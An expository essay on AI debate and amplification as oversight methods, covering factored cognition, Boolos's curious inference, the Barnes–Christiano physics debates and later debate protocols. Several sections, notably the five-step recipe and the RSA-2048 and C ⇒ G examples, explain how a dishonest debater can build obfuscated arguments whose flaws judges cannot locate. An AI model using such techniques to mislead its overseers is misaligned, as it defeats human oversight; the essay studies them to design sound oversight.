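A commenter on the 2019 post guessed that HCH would have to take the theorem prover apart, work out why it succeeds and then reason the same way. The commenter found this plausible but did not see why it would be quick. Disentangling a convoluted algorithm may require new theory. To understand a prover like Ramanujan, people might first need a good account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and then have to discover that the prover guides its search with an approximation of that account.

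The computation HCH needs could therefore grow faster than the prover's own, perhaps faster than any fixed power of it. If the prover takes a million steps, HCH would take ten million if it needs ten times as many, but a trillion if it needs the square. In the second case, developers who insisted on understanding their systems would fall behind those who did not. Developers could instead reject any program that HCH cannot understand within its computation limit. This is safer, but it might rule out provers that have insights people lack.

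Christiano was aware of the difficulty. He wrote that an understandable argument for why a strategy works might be much larger than the strategy itself, and much harder to find. He also expected that some good strategies have no clean argument in their favour.

One of Christiano's examples is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large table of numbers, maximising one mathematical property of the table subject to certain constraints, and reads the forecast from a corner. Each row corresponds to some fact about the world, but the program doesn't specify which. An overseer who wanted to know what the rest of the table implied would have to find the correspondence. Christiano hoped that finding it would not be much harder than finding the program, because the right correspondence would explain both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts are good.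 He called this discussion speculative. He also thought that none of the practical versions of HCH or debate he listed was likely to be universal without further ideas, even if the idealised versions were.

Neither side had a proof. The commenter gave reasons why reverse engineering could take a lot of work, and Christiano gave a reason to hope that it usually doesn't. The answer could also differ from one program to another.

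### The step that stays inside a person

Rafael Harth's essay *Intuition* is about the steps that a human still has to do. In HCH, someone has to combine the answers at each node, and in a debate, the judge has to decide whether the last statement is true. Both steps happen in a person's head, and nobody can split them further.

Rohin Shah had raised the Ramanujan case on a podcast, saying that such "magic flashes of intuition" would be the hard cases for factored cognition. Harth thinks it is a mistake to treat intuition as a special way of thinking. When someone catches a ball, their brain does something equivalent to solving equations of motion, but they have no access to the calculation. The answer to 5 times 8 also just appears, but nobody calls that intuition, because anyone can justify it afterwards by adding. Someone who feels that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two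 minutes later will cite the proof from then on, although it was not why they believed the conjecture. Harth concludes that people say "intuition" when they cannot explain a result, and that nearly all the steps of any thought are hidden.

On this view, each person has a stock of operations they can carry out without conscious work, which Harth calls cognitive primitives. Most people have one for 5 × 8. A chess professional has many for judging positions, and Ramanujan had a very powerful one for certain equations. Someone without the relevant primitive can sometimes reach the result by combining smaller ones, for example by doubling repeatedly to work out a large power of two.

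A scheme based on factored cognition must either rely on the primitives its people already have or help them acquire new ones. Harth thinks new primitives come mostly from talent and long experience, often thousands of hours, which neither HCH nor debate can provide. Starting with an expert helps, but the expert will not acquire many new primitives during the process.

This is a more serious problem for HCH than for debate, because a debate judge needs only the primitives used in the final step. In the house-number puzzle, that step is a sum. The judge will struggle if the dispute ends in a question that only an expert's intuition can settle, such as whether a chess position is good.

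### Bad arguments with flaws that people can explain

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, proposed in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that debate might not require that good arguments can be decomposed. He started from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if a future would be terrible by people's own values, someone could explain to them why. Demski extended this to arguments, supposing that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation of what is wrong with it that a person would accept. A defeater can itself be a bad argument, in which case it has a defeater too.

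Suppose a debater says that the answer to the house puzzle is x = 205 and n = 290. The opponent replies that the house numbers on the left add up to 20,910 and those on the right to 21,080. The judge needs only this one objection, not a tree of subclaims. In the same way, a debater could propose a formula based on long experience with similar formulas, and it would stand until the opponent named a number for which it fails.

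Demski modelled the judge as someone who makes mistakes until another person points them out. In his example, a person choosing a delivery route with an AI adviser approves any route described as "peaceful" or "democratic" without checking its length. The later turns of the debate serve to expose such tricks. They add little to the range of questions the judge can answer, so under Demski's model debate would cover roughly NP rather than PSPACE.

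Demski's version also scores every turn separately. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive objection, and the debater whose argument it defeats loses two. In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI recommends a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and recommends doughnuts for the office. It gains a point and the first AI loses two. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts, so it gains a point and the second AI loses two. The second AI concedes. If the penalty were only one point, a debater could make a false but convincing objection, be refuted, and end up no worse off. Demski wanted lying to leave a debater worse off than conceding.

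Shah disagreed with him on two matters in a long exchange of comments. One was the scoring. Shah pointed out that if the first debater lies, the second may prefer to stay silent. An honest objection earns the second debater one point but also loses them 2p points on average, where p is the probability that the liar answers it convincingly, so objecting is worthwhile only when p is below 50%. More generally, if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones.

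Demski conceded that his scoring would help only under rather strange assumptions, which would make debate look hopeless anyway. He was still reluctant to assume that honest arguments have no convincing false replies, and preferred to think that such replies exist but are harder to find during training. He admitted that this would be difficult to establish, and that spelling it out had made him somewhat less confident in debate.

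The other disagreement was whether Demski had done without factored cognition. Shah argued that Demski's assumption implied the weak version, because one could build a tree for any correct answer by asking at each node for the best objection and the best reply to it. Demski replied that a person could not verify the leaves of such a tree, since they would have to trust that the debaters had found the best objections. He also pointed out that some correct answers have no supporting argument. If Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, then "fish" is the correct answer to what he ate for lunch that day, but no tree leads to it. Shah conceded that Demski's assumptions did not seem to imply the weak version.

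Demski's idea is therefore still a separate, weaker basis for debate. A judge could benefit from a debater's intuition without seeing it broken into steps. But the opponent must still be able to find the flaw in a bad argument, so obfuscated arguments remain a problem.

### What a missing concept costs

A judge may also be unable to follow an objection because it uses a concept they don't know. In principle, a debater can always replace a term with its definition, then replace the terms in that definition, and continue until only words the judge knows remain. But suppose each definition uses ten concepts from the level below, and a term is six levels above everyday language. Its full definition would contain a million everyday terms and take more than eleven days to read at one term per second.

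Teaching the concepts takes far less time. Suppose there are ten concepts on each of the six levels, and the definitions on each level combine concepts from the previous one in different ways. Sixty definitions then cover all the concepts, and their 600 terms take about ten minutes to read at the same speed. Each further level makes the full expansion ten times longer but adds only ten definitions to the lesson.

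A debate that expanded only the disputed component at each level, as in the prime-counting tree, would show the judge just sixty terms. But the judge would have to reason with terms they do not understand, as with the free functor. Absorbing sixty definitions would also take longer than reading them. Someone who has just learned what a continued fraction is won't think of one when they hear a puzzle about a row of houses.

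Proofs grow in the same way when they cannot reuse intermediate results. In logic, the "cut" rule lets a proof establish a lemma once and then use it repeatedly. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) gives an example of a proof that splits in two at each of d levels and uses the same lemma at the end of every branch. Without cut, the proof must contain 2ᵈ copies of the lemma's derivation, which is more than a million when d is 20.

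### Boolos's curious inference

The most extreme example comes from logic. Boolos (1987), in *A curious inference*, gave an argument with five premises, here in ordinary function notation:

1. For every n, f(n, 1) = s(1).
2. For every x, f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x))).
3. For every n and x, f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x)).
4. D(1).
5. For every x, if D(x), then D(s(x)).

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 is short for s(s(s(s(1)))). Here s(x) can be read as "the next number after x", and D as any property that 1 has and that the next number has whenever a number has it.

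The function f grows very fast. Under the premises, f(1, x) is 2x and f(2, x) is 2ˣ. The value of f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. A stack of five twos equals a number with 19,729 digits, and f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos. The number in the conclusion, f(5, 5), is far larger.

First-order logic can make statements about all objects, but not about all sets of objects. The obvious way to derive the conclusion in it is to start from D(1) and apply the fifth premise repeatedly until reaching f(5, 5). Lemmas allow some shortcuts, but Boolos proved that any derivation in a standard first-order system, taken from a textbook by Benson Mates, still contains at least f(4, 4) symbols. Repeatedly halving the derivation, as Alice and Bob halved the range of primes, would not make it manageable, because the number of splits needed to reach a single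 line could be about as large as an exponential stack of 65,535 twos.

Second-order logic, which can also make statements about all sets, provides a proof that takes about a page. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out in detail. The key is one definition. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains s(x). Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof then goes as follows:

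1. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
2. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has property D.
3. If x is in N, so is f(1, x). This holds for x = 1, because f(1, 1) = s(1). If it holds for x, it holds for s(x), because f(1, s(x)) is two steps after f(1, x).
4. Suppose that, for some n, f(n, x) is in N whenever x is. Then the same is true of s(n). It holds for x = 1, because f(s(n), 1) = s(1). If f(s(n), x) is in N, then so is f(n, f(s(n), x)), by the supposition, and premise 3 makes this equal to f(s(n), s(x)).
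5. Therefore f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are. In particular, f(5, 5) is in N, so it has property D.

People readily see that this conclusion follows, without having to calculate f(5, 5). Boolos thought the example therefore showed that first-order systems are a poor model of how people recognise that a conclusion follows.

Everyday reasoning contains milder versions. Ketland's *Some more curious inferences* (2005) considers a room with 100 people, each of whom lives in one of the 99 houses on a street. Anyone who can count the people and compare the two numbers can see that at least two of them share a house, but a first-order derivation that never mentions numbers or sets would probably run to more than 100 million symbols.

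Boolos's theorem proves that, without a single definition, a page of reasoning can become a text too long for the universe to hold. The theorem is about formal derivations, and it doesn't show that any AI system has concepts that people lack. His example is also a favourable one for teaching, because the missing concept takes two sentences to define and is familiar to anyone who has studied mathematical induction.

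Later work with computers separated the definition from the rest of the proof. By 2007 researchers had entered Boolos's proof into two proof-checking programs. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) then tested how much of it programs could find on their own. They used automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by applying logical rules, in a logic that allows statements about sets. None of the provers could solve the problem without help.

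The researchers then added two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of the statement that f(x, y) belongs to every such set. A prover called E found a proof in 13.8 seconds with 45 inferences, and two other provers took about 86 and 231 seconds. E found the lemmas without assistance, including the crucial one that carries the result from n to s(n). When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, E took 0.3 seconds.

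Benzmüller and colleagues explain that the provers failed to invent the definitions because their designers had concentrated on searching without cut, which makes the search more reliable but excludes some short proofs. They suggest that a prover could introduce such a definition whenever a problem describes a function by recursion, as the first three premises do. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), a person still supplies the definition of an inductive property, and the provers then finish the proof in milliseconds.

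## Factoring RSA-2048 and the physics debates of 2020

The step-by-step derivation of Boolos's conclusion is astronomically long, but every step is correct. Other long arguments can contain a mistake that someone has to find. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew little physics.

### Icebergs in bathtubs

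Most of the puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. A longer version on a physics forum, *Icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, has three baths full to the brim, each with an iceberg floating in it. One iceberg contains air, one contains unfrozen water and one contains a railway spike.

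A floating object displaces its own weight in water. When the ice melts, it becomes exactly that much water, so the level stays the same. Air and unfrozen water in the iceberg don't change this, but a spike does. While the iceberg carries a one-kilogram spike, the spike's weight displaces a litre of water. Once the spike lies on the bottom, it displaces only its own volume, about 0.13 litres, so the level falls.

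In the debates described in *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, two people who understood a physics puzzle stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The team avoided questions that experts could answer only by observation. A puzzle about slinkies caused trouble because videos show exactly what the toy does, but the debaters could not find a convincing explanation of why.

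The early debates were free exchanges of text, and they failed even with bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could avoid a question by pretending not to understand it and asking one in return. The team changed the rules each time it found a new way for the dishonest side to win.

| Problem | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodges questions and changes the subject | Debaters list explicit claims, then spend the next round on one disputed claim; whoever wins the last round wins the debate |
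| Each claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
| Wording is ambiguous | Debaters can cross-examine earlier copies of their opponent |
| The dishonest debater returns to the same point forever | Choosing the next disputed claim costs a small part of the chooser's score |
| Overconfident probabilities win too often | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities instead of wins |
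| One of two claims must be false, but nobody knows which | Debaters give each probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true |

Barnes explained the payments to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP. An honest debater who knows where the error is can pay at every round, because reaching the error wins the debate and more than recovers the payments. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps paying without ever reaching an error.

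The scoring rule addresses a different temptation, which is to overstate one's confidence. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what actually happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic rule, each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The honest debater then loses 0.098 points on average and the dishonest one 0.184, because the dishonest debater loses much more in the 2% of cases where the event doesn't happen.

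The team also needed better judges, since many online workers read carelessly. It accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020) advertised for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Barnes expected the honest side to win if it understood its answer and had practised a little.

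### Cross-examination and the step from PSPACE to NEXP

In the iceberg puzzle, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that does not make the water spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is none. The dishonest debater could switch between these meanings depending on which part of the argument the honest debater challenged. With only 250 characters per turn, the honest debater struggled to explain the switch to a judge.

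In cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot tell which answer would help. If it gives the same answer every time, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that this answer makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

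Because nobody can save a copy of a person, the human debaters could instead return to an earlier round whenever one of them gave an unexpected answer. The team also considered bringing in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the original claim.

Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory, because it lets the debaters argue about an object far too long for the transcript. Without it, debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can find the best play in any game with a short transcript by trying every continuation in turn, using little memory.

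Halving a long computation works only if the debaters can write down the computer's state at each midpoint. If the state is too long for the judge to read, the dishonest debater can describe it vaguely and keep reinterpreting it. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the dishonest debater for, say, the 5,000th digit of the state at any point in the computation. To avoid contradictions, the dishonest debater has to commit to every digit of every state from the start. An opponent with unlimited computation can then work out which half contains an error.

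Barnes and colleagues concluded that cross-examination raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems where a "yes" answer may need an exponentially long proof. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) places one form of amplification between those two classes, at EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. All these results assume that the participants have unlimited computation.

### Water from two pipes

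That assumption had already caused trouble by the end of 2019. In one debate, about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. Without friction, the jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle says that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, which seemed to imply that one pipe had more pressure and a longer jet. That argument also ignored friction, so it had to be wrong somewhere. Barnes was fairly sure of this but, as the honest debater, could not say which step was wrong.

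A judge could have decided that the argument from perpetual motion was simpler and more convincing. The team did not want to rely on that, because it hoped to use debate in fields where judges cannot weigh whole arguments against each other.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob may have to guess even if he can estimate the counts. Suppose Alice overstates a total by 8. The range splits into about a million blocks (2²⁰), and the debaters can count exactly only within a single block and must estimate anything larger. Alice divides her excess evenly between the two halves at each split, so Bob cannot tell from his estimates which half to challenge. After three splits the excess is one, and from then on only one half can contain it. Bob must then guess correctly seventeen times, a chance of roughly one in 131,000.

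### What makes an argument obfuscated

The Bernoulli argument was an early example of the obfuscated argument problem. In their December 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as one that has a few flawed steps neither debater can locate and is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find a flaw. Judges cannot just distrust large arguments, because some honest ones are as long and would also fail if a few steps were wrong.

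*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in terms of computation. A dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little compute but forces the honest debater to solve an intractable problem to win. Debate needs refuting a lie to be easier than lying, but in these cases it is harder.

### Two arguments about RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, and in 2020 nobody knew what they were. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

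People can know that a number is not prime without knowing any of its factors. Fermat discovered that if p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 cannot be prime, although nothing in this calculation mentions 7 or 13. A computer can run tests of this sort on RSA-2048 in a moment. The honest debater therefore runs a test T and backs it up with a proof:

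```
RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors, because test T says so   true
├── Lemma L is true                                          true
└── If L is true, T is right whenever it calls
    a number composite                                       true
```

The dishonest debater picks a number X and replies:

```
RSA-2048 has no smaller prime factors                        false
├── It has none below X                                      ┐ one is false,
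└── It has none from X up to its square root                 ┘ nobody knows which
```

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The dishonest debater chooses X so that RSA-2048's smaller prime factor seems equally likely to be above or below X.

In Barnes and Christiano's wording, one claim covers every prime above X, with no upper limit. This gives the honest debater a clue, because one of the two prime factors is below the square root and the other is above it. The claim that there are no factors above X must be false if X is below the square root, and the claim that there are none below X must be false if X is above it. Limiting the claims to primes up to the square root removes this clue.

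The honest debater now has to say which claim is wrong. Anyone who could always do this could factor RSA-2048 by splitting the range repeatedly, since about a thousand correct answers would identify the smaller prime. The honest debater can therefore say only that one of the two claims must be false, because the proof that RSA-2048 is composite is sound. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that some step in that proof must be false, without saying which, because the argument that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors is sound.

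Expanding the arguments doesn't help. The dishonest debater's claims eventually shrink to ranges small enough for the judge to check by division, and almost none of those ranges contains a factor. An honest debater who guessed at every split would find the range with the prime about once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Every step of the honest proof that the judge checks is also correct. In both cases the judge sees an argument that has passed every check and an opponent who says there is a mistake somewhere else.

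Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest proof is short enough for the judge to check in full. The honest debater could also explain that finding a mistake in such a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so an opponent's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that there is none. Judges could then learn to distrust arguments that only divide an infeasible search into parts.

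*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a trap for such a debater. The honest side multiplies two secret primes and shows the product to a fresh copy of the opponent. If the copy denies that there is a factor in a range where the honest side knows there is one, the judge can see that it is bluffing. But a commenter pointed out that the copy could say it does not know. The honest side would then need to show that its product and the original number are equally hard to factor, and the researchers did not know how to make that step rigorous. The trap also requires problems that someone can create together with their solutions. The post gives an example where this is infeasible, based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can efficiently reverse.

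### The physics trees

With physics questions, the honest argument is often neither short nor obviously different in kind from the dishonest one. One example is a ball that swings around a pole on a string, which gets shorter as it winds around the pole. Orzel (2006), in *Shoot the Hostage*, used conservation of energy to conclude that the ball's speed stays the same until it hits the pole. A tempting argument for the wrong answer is that skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms, so the ball should speed up as it gets closer to the pole.

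The energy argument shows that the comparison with the skater must fail, but it does not show where. To find the error, someone has to notice that the string pulls the ball towards the edge of the pole instead of its centre, which gradually reduces the ball's angular momentum, while the skater's stays constant. A physicist can find this error easily, but it would be much harder to find among dozens of claims about forces.

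Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for building such arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that assuming the subclaim would really help your case, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
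5. Defend both of these claims in the same way.

After enough rounds, the debater either is defending a claim that happens to be true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could do this for every physics question they had studied. They published trees for the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every node. At the early splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

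They also drew parts of honest trees for comparison. Some already had about 30 nodes with less than half the tree expanded. If each of 30 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 74%. The largest disagreement over a probability at any leaf was 96% versus about 100%. A judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

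An honest argument tree may also look artificial. Experts take shortcuts based on experience, but in a debate they have to justify each shortcut or do without it. Judges therefore can't reject an argument just because nobody would have reached the conclusion that way. Barnes told Filan that an argument in mechanics could look suspicious because it used forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but expected that the reasons would often come down to a feeling developed by working through many physics problems, which is hard to pass on to a judge.

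The evidence for this is fairly thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters could do this reliably. The researchers had made several such arguments, reviewed them and judged that anyone could get good at making them with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It was also less clear that these arguments helped in free-text debates, because dishonest debaters already had simpler tricks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, a description that fits the Bernoulli argument better than the trees, which the researchers built on purpose.

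### One false claim in a million

Formal logic shows how a false argument can have just one flaw however far the debaters expand it. Here is a slightly simplified version of Barnes and Christiano's example. To support a false claim G, the dishonest debater picks some proposition C that is equally likely to be true or false, and claims that

1. C ⇒ G
2. (C ⇒ G) ⇒ G

The arrow means "implies", and an implication is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. If both claims were true, G would follow. Since G is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on C:

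| | C ⇒ G | (C ⇒ G) ⇒ G |
|---|---|---|
| C is true | false | true |
| C is false | true | false |

An honest debater who does not know whether C is true can only guess which claim to attack. The dishonest debater then splits both claims again, using a new proposition each time. A true claim always splits into two true ones, and the false claim splits into one true and one false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, and exactly one is false. The claims get longer with each split, so nobody would argue this way in practice, but the example shows that a debater can hide a flaw without knowing anything about where it is.

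A debate follows one path through the tree and ends at one leaf. If the honest debater has to choose branches at random, a thousand debates amount to a thousand random checks. The table gives the chance that at least one of these checks finds a flaw in an argument with a million leaves.

| Flawed leaves out of 1,000,000 | Chance that 1,000 random checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
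| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.996% |

A checker who samples leaves at random from a tree of one million needs about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a flaw if 1% of the leaves are flawed, but 950,000 if only one leaf is flawed.

Training could try to compensate by imposing a huge penalty on any debater caught in a false claim, which might work with a perfect judge. But if the judge wrongly rejects one sound leaf in a hundred, 1,000 checks of an honest argument will produce about ten false alarms. An obfuscated argument with one flaw will also produce about ten alarms, so both would be penalized about equally. If 1% of the obfuscated argument's leaves are flawed, there will be about twenty alarms, a noticeable but not dramatic difference.

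Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would have found a flaw if there were one. An argument can meet this condition by being small, so that random checks cover most of it, or by being robust, meaning that its conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are wrong. An argument based on a hundred separate studies may hold even if several are wrong, whereas a proof fails if a single step does. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

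### From NEXP to MA

This takes debate from NEXP down to the complexity class MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur, an ordinary computer, checks it in polynomial time. MA differs from NP only in that Arthur may use random coin tosses and accept a small chance of error.

The NEXP result depends on an honest debater who can find the one error in an exponentially long argument. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to be able to do this in general. They hoped that a model might represent a problem in a clever way that let it find the solution even when any argument people could follow would be exponentially long. The debaters could then unpack only the disputed parts of the argument. But a model's representation may not help it find a flaw in an argument that an opponent has built quite differently.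 If it doesn't, the honest debater can check the argument only by going through it.

A commenter asked why the debaters could not write out their full arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how the team would probably run debates in practice, but it limits debate to arguments short enough for the debaters to write out. The commenter's proposal can therefore only settle questions in the complexity class MA.

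Under this limit, a debater who can write a billion steps can cover a tree that splits in two only 30 times, while the prime-counting debate for numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ relied on a tree that splits 100 times. If both sides can write everything out, they may not need a debate, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could check both arguments for errors. Barnes and Christiano admitted that a restriction to MA might sound academic, but they thought it had caused serious problems in their experiments with people.

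### Why amplification has the same problem

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but it still depends on how someone splits the question. When a commenter asked how obfuscated arguments would affect amplification, Barnes answered that the equivalent is a decomposition that contains questions the model does not know how to answer.

Suppose a person, H, asks whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor below its square root. H could have copies of the model run a primality test and check the proof behind it, and would get the right answer. H could instead split the range of possible factors into a huge number of intervals and ask about each one. The model's best guess for each interval would be "no", which is nearly always right. H would combine the answers correctly and conclude that RSA-2048 is prime, and the model would then train on this false answer.

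The tree gives the wrong answer even though nobody meant to deceive anyone or combined the answers wrongly. Barnes argued that people can't always tell such a tree from one that gives the right answer unless they expand all of it. Here, a sensible H would notice that a primality test is the better approach. In a field where H has no such guide, a bad decomposition may look as reasonable as a good one. Barnes made this argument in only two sentences and planned a longer post, which a later commenter could not find.

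### Two ways out

Barnes and Christiano saw two directions for further work. One was to trust what models learn from data without justifying it again in each debate. Suppose a debater says that starting from energy instead of forces usually gives the right answer to physics problems. The only evidence may be that it worked on thousands of past problems. In principle, the debaters could split that record in half and argue about which half is wrong, but they will not remember every example, so the honest debater would again have to guess.

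Christiano and Barnes hoped to use imitative generalisation here. Barnes explained the method to Filan with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training pictures stands on snow, an ordinary model may learn that snow means husky, and then fail on a husky in a field. Imitative generalisation searches for a written guide to the breeds. People use each candidate guide to label the training pictures, and also judge how plausible the guide is in itself. "Label it a husky if there is snow" and "label it a husky if it is large, fluffy and looks like a wolf" fit the training pictures equally well, but people find the second more plausible. They then use the chosen guide to label new pictures, and a model learns from those labels.

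For harder subjects the guide might be enormous, and people would need help from debate or amplification to assess it. Barnes did not think any existing version would work. The main difficulty was finding a form for the guide that a computer can optimise as easily as a neural network but that people can still understand.

The other direction was to find a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find. Researchers have since designed debate protocols around this idea, but *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes all of them as insufficient in some respect. It calls for a protocol that brings back counterarguments and cross-examination while still avoiding obfuscated arguments.

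## Judging a claim by sampling its evidence: debate protocols, 2023 to 2026

The debates about RSA-2048 and the ball on a string failed because neither debater could find a flaw with reasonable effort. Between 2023 and 2026 researchers designed three protocols for debaters with limited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind worked on all three.

Each protocol models human judgment as an oracle that both the judge and the debaters can query. The debaters' queries stand for a trained model's predictions of what a person would say, so only the judge's queries take up human time.

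The oracle is also why debate uses two debaters. A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any fact in PSPACE, but the verifier needs an exact description of the computation. Nobody has one for human judgment, and the theorem fails when part of the computation is a black box. Two competing provers can get around this.

### Writing out the whole argument

A misplaced comma in a contract can cost a company millions, but no developer could afford to have a lawyer read an entire contract to produce one training label. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed the following procedure for such cases:

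1. Alice writes out every step of her work. Where a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob goes through the steps and points to one that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step alone. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing them in order. For work of T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge answers one question, however long the work is. Bob doesn't have to guess which branch contains the flaw, as he had to with RSA-2048, because Alice has already expanded every branch. After training, developers would run the same exchange without a human judge and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

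People often disagree about a single step, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn that leaves out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

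This works well only if small errors do not accumulate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this risk with a number K, defined so that if the probabilities of human answers shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. The number of human judgments grows with K², so once K reaches about the square root of the number of steps, the method needs about as many judgments as checking every step. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires the judge to check Alice's estimate to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million sampled answers. That number does not grow with the length of the work, but a practical version would have to accept a much rougher estimate.

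If people's answers are consistent, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits a judge must read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose a computation has 2³⁰ (about a billion) simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob gives the position of a result he disputes. The judge reads 30 bits to learn the position and three more to learn the operation's output and two inputs.

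The debaters do most of the work, since they have to write out and check everything in steps that a person could judge. For a programming task, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Debate is therefore still limited to arguments short enough to write out, a restriction Barnes and Christiano had accepted in 2020.

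One way to shorten the work is to let Alice use steps that only an AI can judge, and to expand just the step Bob disputes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this brings back obfuscated arguments, because Alice can choose steps whose truth neither debater knows.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He estimates how likely each subclaim is, and Alice has to find an error in his estimates:

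1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. Bob's new numbers imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains points. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
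5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice gains or loses points depending on how Bob's probability compares with the verdict.

Each round is worth many times as much as the one before.

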